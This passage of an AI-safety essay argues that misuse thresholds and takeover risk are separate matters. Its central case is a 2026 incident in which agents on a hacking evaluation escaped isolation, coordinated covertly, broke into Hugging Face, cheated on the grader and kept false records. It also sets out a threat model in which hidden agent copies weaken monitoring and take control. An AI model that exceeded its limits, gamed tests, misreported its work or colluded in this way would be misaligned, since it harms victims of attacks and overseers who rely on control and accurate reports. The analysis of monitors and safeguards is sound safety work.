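Despite this overlap, a model can be very dangerous in one way and hardly dangerous in the other.

| | Little importance for takeover | Great importance for takeover |
|---|---|---|
| **High uplift for outside attackers** | A narrow biological design tool that anyone can download | A general AI agent, skilled at hacking and biology, with published weights |
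| **Low uplift for outside attackers** | A program that transcribes speech | An automated AI researcher used only inside the company that built it |

A biological design tool might suggest changes that make a virus spread more easily. It would mostly help people who already knew how to work with viruses, and for them the uplift could be large. But the tool makes no plans, has no access to other computers and does nothing until somebody runs it, so it could not take over by itself. A more general AI system could still use the tool in its own attack, just as a person could.

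An automated researcher offers outsiders no help as long as they can't reach it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first and never to release some of them. In one of the report's two main scenarios, a "scheming" AI secretly pursues its own aims while doing the company's research, and could gather resources and influence later models unnoticed. In the other, rapid progress inside a company gives the company power that nobody outside can see or check, which could eventually disrupt democratic government.

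A developer that tests for misuse only before public release might never test a system it keeps for internal use. That system might also be some way below the takeover limit but still matter for takeover because of the successors it helps to build.

Each cell describes a model and how people use it. If thieves stole the automated researcher's weights, the model would immediately move to the top row. Even without a theft, an executive with private access could use it to plan a coup.

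### The Hugging Face incident

The incident behind Hugging Face's disclosure began as a test for misuse. OpenAI ran several of its models on the ExploitGym evaluation to measure how well they could hack. When it first disclosed its part in the incident on July 21, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had deliberately run the test without the classifiers that stop customers from using its models in attacks.

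OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and then broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to. There they obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company had never intended to release. Agents running Sol also took part.

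The agents were trying to do well on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Many agents had already got the correct answers by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face, partly because they believed the automated grader would also check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the continued attacks did not raise their scores.

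METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour independently. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) describes what she learned as one of the investigators. About 1,200 agents had found unauthorised ways to communicate, and 700 of them worked together on the attack. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained false records of what an agent had done.

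But some agents recognised the activity as unethical and left, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

### Reading a misuse threshold as nearness to takeover

Seventeen days after first disclosing the incident, OpenAI announced Astra's possible Critical rating in cybersecurity, and the two pieces of news were easy to confuse. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presented the possible rating as the latest sign of rapid progress in hacking, after other models had worked outside their test limits. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news story on US congressman Ted Lieu's website, covered the rating alongside security incidents at several AI companies and efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

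It is reasonable to report these events together, but a reader could easily conclude that a Critical rating means an AI is about to escape human control. The incident is evidence against this. OpenAI said that Astra was not involved. GPT-5.6 Sol was, and OpenAI said it had rated that model only High. The agents' skill mattered, but so did their readiness to cheat, their numbers and the lack of monitoring, which a cybersecurity rating does not measure.

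Crossing a misuse threshold can be some evidence of takeover capability, since better hacking makes escape easier, but a developer can't infer from it how the model would do at the later stages of a takeover. A model that crosses a biological threshold by helping undergraduates grow viruses may be no better at escaping than before.

Cotra makes a more serious case, which does not depend on any misuse threshold, that takeover is getting closer. She says that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover. She cites the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition of their projects and their willingness to deceive.

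She thinks another change of that size could lead agents to try to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. In August, she expected leading agents to be capable of this within about six months. The group could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group could gain control of the company's AI development, and it could seize power once governments and armies depended on the resulting systems.

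This is better evidence about takeover than a cybersecurity rating, because it concerns what agents do when nobody asked them to attack. But "more than 50% of the way" describes a change in behaviour, not a probability. A commenter on her article listed several ways AI might take over and thought most would not be available within six months. Another took her forecast to mean that agents could establish a hidden foothold by then, with takeover coming later if at all. That is the more natural reading. The later steps require people to keep giving the systems more power, and the incident is little evidence of whether they would.

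### Reading a passed misuse test as proof against takeover

A model can pass a misuse test for reasons unrelated to takeover. It may refuse harmful requests that it could carry out. It may add little to the tools attackers already have, even though those tools would be valuable to an AI acting for itself. Or the test may cover only biology, while the model's most dangerous skill is corrupting the training of its successors.

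Some safeguards reflect a milder version of the mistaken belief that a good result on a misuse test rules out takeover, though developers do not openly claim this. OpenAI's rule that only Critical models need safeguards during development makes sense if the main danger comes from customers. But GPT-5.6 Sol was below the Critical level, and its agents took part in a real attack during an internal test. The example is imperfect because a different model did most of the damage and OpenAI had some protections in place. Still, the model's rating below Critical was a poor guide to how carefully OpenAI needed to contain its agents.

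Testing one agent at a time can also hide what many agents could do together. OpenAI believes that the agents' message boards let them pool their work and achieve far more than any single agent could. Suppose each agent has a 0.5% chance of finding a way past a barrier, and any agent that succeeds tells the rest. A tester who runs one agent will almost certainly see it fail. If 700 agents make independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

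> 1 − 0.995<sup>700</sup> ≈ 97%

The figure would be lower if real agents all failed for the same reason, and higher if they built on one another's partial successes. A tester therefore needs to know how many copies a developer will run and whether they can communicate. Both bear on Karnofsky's argument that AI could win by numbers, and a misuse test built around one person and one chatbot does not account for either.

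### Answering one danger with safeguards for the other

OpenAI acknowledged that it had not extended the safeguards on its released models to all of its internal evaluations. It had developed monitors that read a model's reasoning and used them on many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the evaluations that led to the attack. It later concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Instead, OpenAI detected the suspicious activity on July 19, after Hugging Face had made the break-in public.

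Part of the failure was organisational. One team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board and the internet in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not realise how significant this was. A critic had raised a similar concern more than a year earlier in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcoming the 2025 framework's coverage of misalignment in models used inside the company but calling the safeguards it suggested for this inadequate.

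The two kinds of safety work can interfere with each other. Testers switch off safeguards to measure a model's full ability, so the model is least restrained when it is asked to carry out attacks. OpenAI and outside testers have both had trouble with this. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of the tests during recent evaluations by two outside partners. Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another organisation's system after an independent testing company misconfigured a test.

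Misuse safeguards also hampered the response to the attack. According to The Record, Hugging Face tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the break-in, but the models' safety filters blocked some of this work. The company used open models instead. A request to explain an attack may not contain enough information for a filter to distinguish a victim from an attacker. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access.

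In August, OpenAI changed the way it develops models inside the company. OpenAI described several new requirements:

- Stronger isolation for code that models write, and for other risky work that might reach the internet.
- Monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, this covers every use of tools.
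- A 30-minute limit on the most serious alerts. If staff cannot establish in that time that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
- Stronger evidence, at every stage of training, that a model is behaving as intended.

The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

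These measures cover the gap better than another customer filter would, because they apply even when no customer is involved. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied that the safeguards were a reaction to the Hugging Face incident alone, since Astra's possible Critical rating had also prompted them. The pause was the first time OpenAI had halted part of its development over safety concerns. A misuse threshold and an incident with no human attacker had led to the same response, and OpenAI said it now needed an approach beyond its existing framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to provide structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

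*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the company's report, criticises OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly prosaic. The criticism is partly fair, since isolation and faster alerts do not change a model's goals. OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. This training addresses the behaviour more directly, but it may not work on a future model that is better at hiding what it is doing.

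A safeguard against one danger can also make another worse. Giving only a few trusted people access to a powerful model is a sensible way to keep it from criminals, but that exclusive access makes it easier for those people to stage a coup. Forethought therefore treats abilities differently. It would first give powerful hacking abilities only to people defending critical systems, with several parties monitoring their use, and would usually share strategic planning abilities widely.

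### Different meanings of "safe"

A model at 70 on the invented scale was safe under the takeover definition and unsafe under the misuse definition. People can argue about such a model without noticing that they mean different things by "safe".

The meaning of "the limit of safe capability" also depends on safeguards and the model's own aims. For example, the misuse limit might be at a capability level of 50 without safeguards and 80 with strong ones, while the takeover limit is at 90.

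| What "safe" means | Is the model safe? |
|---|---|
| People could not use it for mass harm, even without safeguards | No |
| People could not use it for mass harm while strong safeguards are working | Yes |
| It could not take over if it tried | Yes |
| It would not try to take over | Its level of capability cannot settle this |

Clear published examples of this confusion are hard to find. In the dispute over whether AI could help solve alignment before it could rebel, both sides were talking about takeover, so it doesn't count as one. But the same kind of confusion is well documented for the term "loss of control".

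*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares definitions of loss of control from research papers, laws and policy documents. They differ on whether the AI must surpass human intelligence or only be sufficiently capable, whether people lose the ability to control it or to oversee it, and whether they could regain control. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a situation with no clear path to regaining control, but the EU's Code of Practice does not imply that the loss is permanent.

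Whether the Hugging Face incident counts as loss of control depends on the definition. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes systems that operate beyond the scope their designers or operators intended, as the agents clearly did. Under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, the incident would not count, because OpenAI stopped the agents and restricted access to the main model. OpenAI's governance framework includes evading a developer's controls in its definition, so the incident arguably qualifies. Yet when OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", it described loss-of-control incidents as a possibility with current models.

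Stix and colleagues suggest replacing the single category with three degrees, based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They placed 12 scenarios from the literature on these two scales.

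The Hugging Face incident was probably a deviation, since the companies contained it within days and the known damage was limited. That label separates what happened from what Cotra fears might happen next, though the incident still matters. Stix and colleagues worry that without such distinctions, people will "cry wolf" over minor events and others will dismiss the whole danger as speculation. Policymakers could also miss real warning signs because nobody had agreed on what counts as one.

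The three degrees still do not measure capability. A weak system with too much access could cause a bounded loss of control, and a system past the takeover limit might never cause any because it never tried to take over. Not every takeover would fit neatly into the strict category either, since people could lose power permanently and survive.

### The case for a single list

Developers have good reasons to test for both dangers from one list of dangerous capabilities, even though the two can be confused in many ways. With a list like the one Shevlane and colleagues proposed, testers don't have to guess how harm will come about. A single list is also simpler. Separate lists would both include hacking, and two teams might run the same tests and each assume that the other was handling the result.

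Many safeguards also serve both purposes, and the Hugging Face incident is some of the best evidence for this. OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make it over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI's automatic review system flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions when run on records from the incident. OpenAI had these protections for its released products, so it could have prevented much of the harm by using more of them internally. But these agents were cheating on a test, so the result is much weaker evidence about a more capable system that knows about the safeguards and has planned how to evade them.

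The overlap is only partial:

| Safeguard | Against outside attackers | Against AI acting for itself | Against insiders planning a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to refuse harmful requests | Helps | Helps little | Helps unless insiders can remove it |
| Protecting the weights | Helps | Makes escape harder | Helps only if it binds executives too |
| Monitoring models' reasoning and actions | Helps | Helps | Helps if people the insiders don't control see the alerts |
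| Isolating the computers where models run | Helps little | Helps | Helps little |
| Limiting access to a few people | Helps | Helps little | Can make a coup easier |

Monitoring and protecting the weights help against all of these dangers, so a developer with limited time could reasonably start there. But both need different designs for different dangers. A monitor that checks only users' requests will miss an agent that acts without being asked, and one that reports only to the chief executive will not protect against danger from that person.

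OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published since then, in November 2026, calls for different safeguards at each stage of a model's life: containment during research, alignment testing and close monitoring when the company uses the model internally, and protection against both misuse and misalignment once outsiders can use it. This approach fits the incident well, since the missing protections depended on where the model was running. It fits coups less well, because a plotter at the top of the company could have authority over every stage.

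A single list works well for deciding which abilities to test. Once a model has one of these abilities, the developer still has to work out who could use it, including the model itself, and what would stop each of them. For hacking, the developer might use a filter to stop customers, an isolated network to stop the model, and a rule that the chief executive needs a second person's approval.
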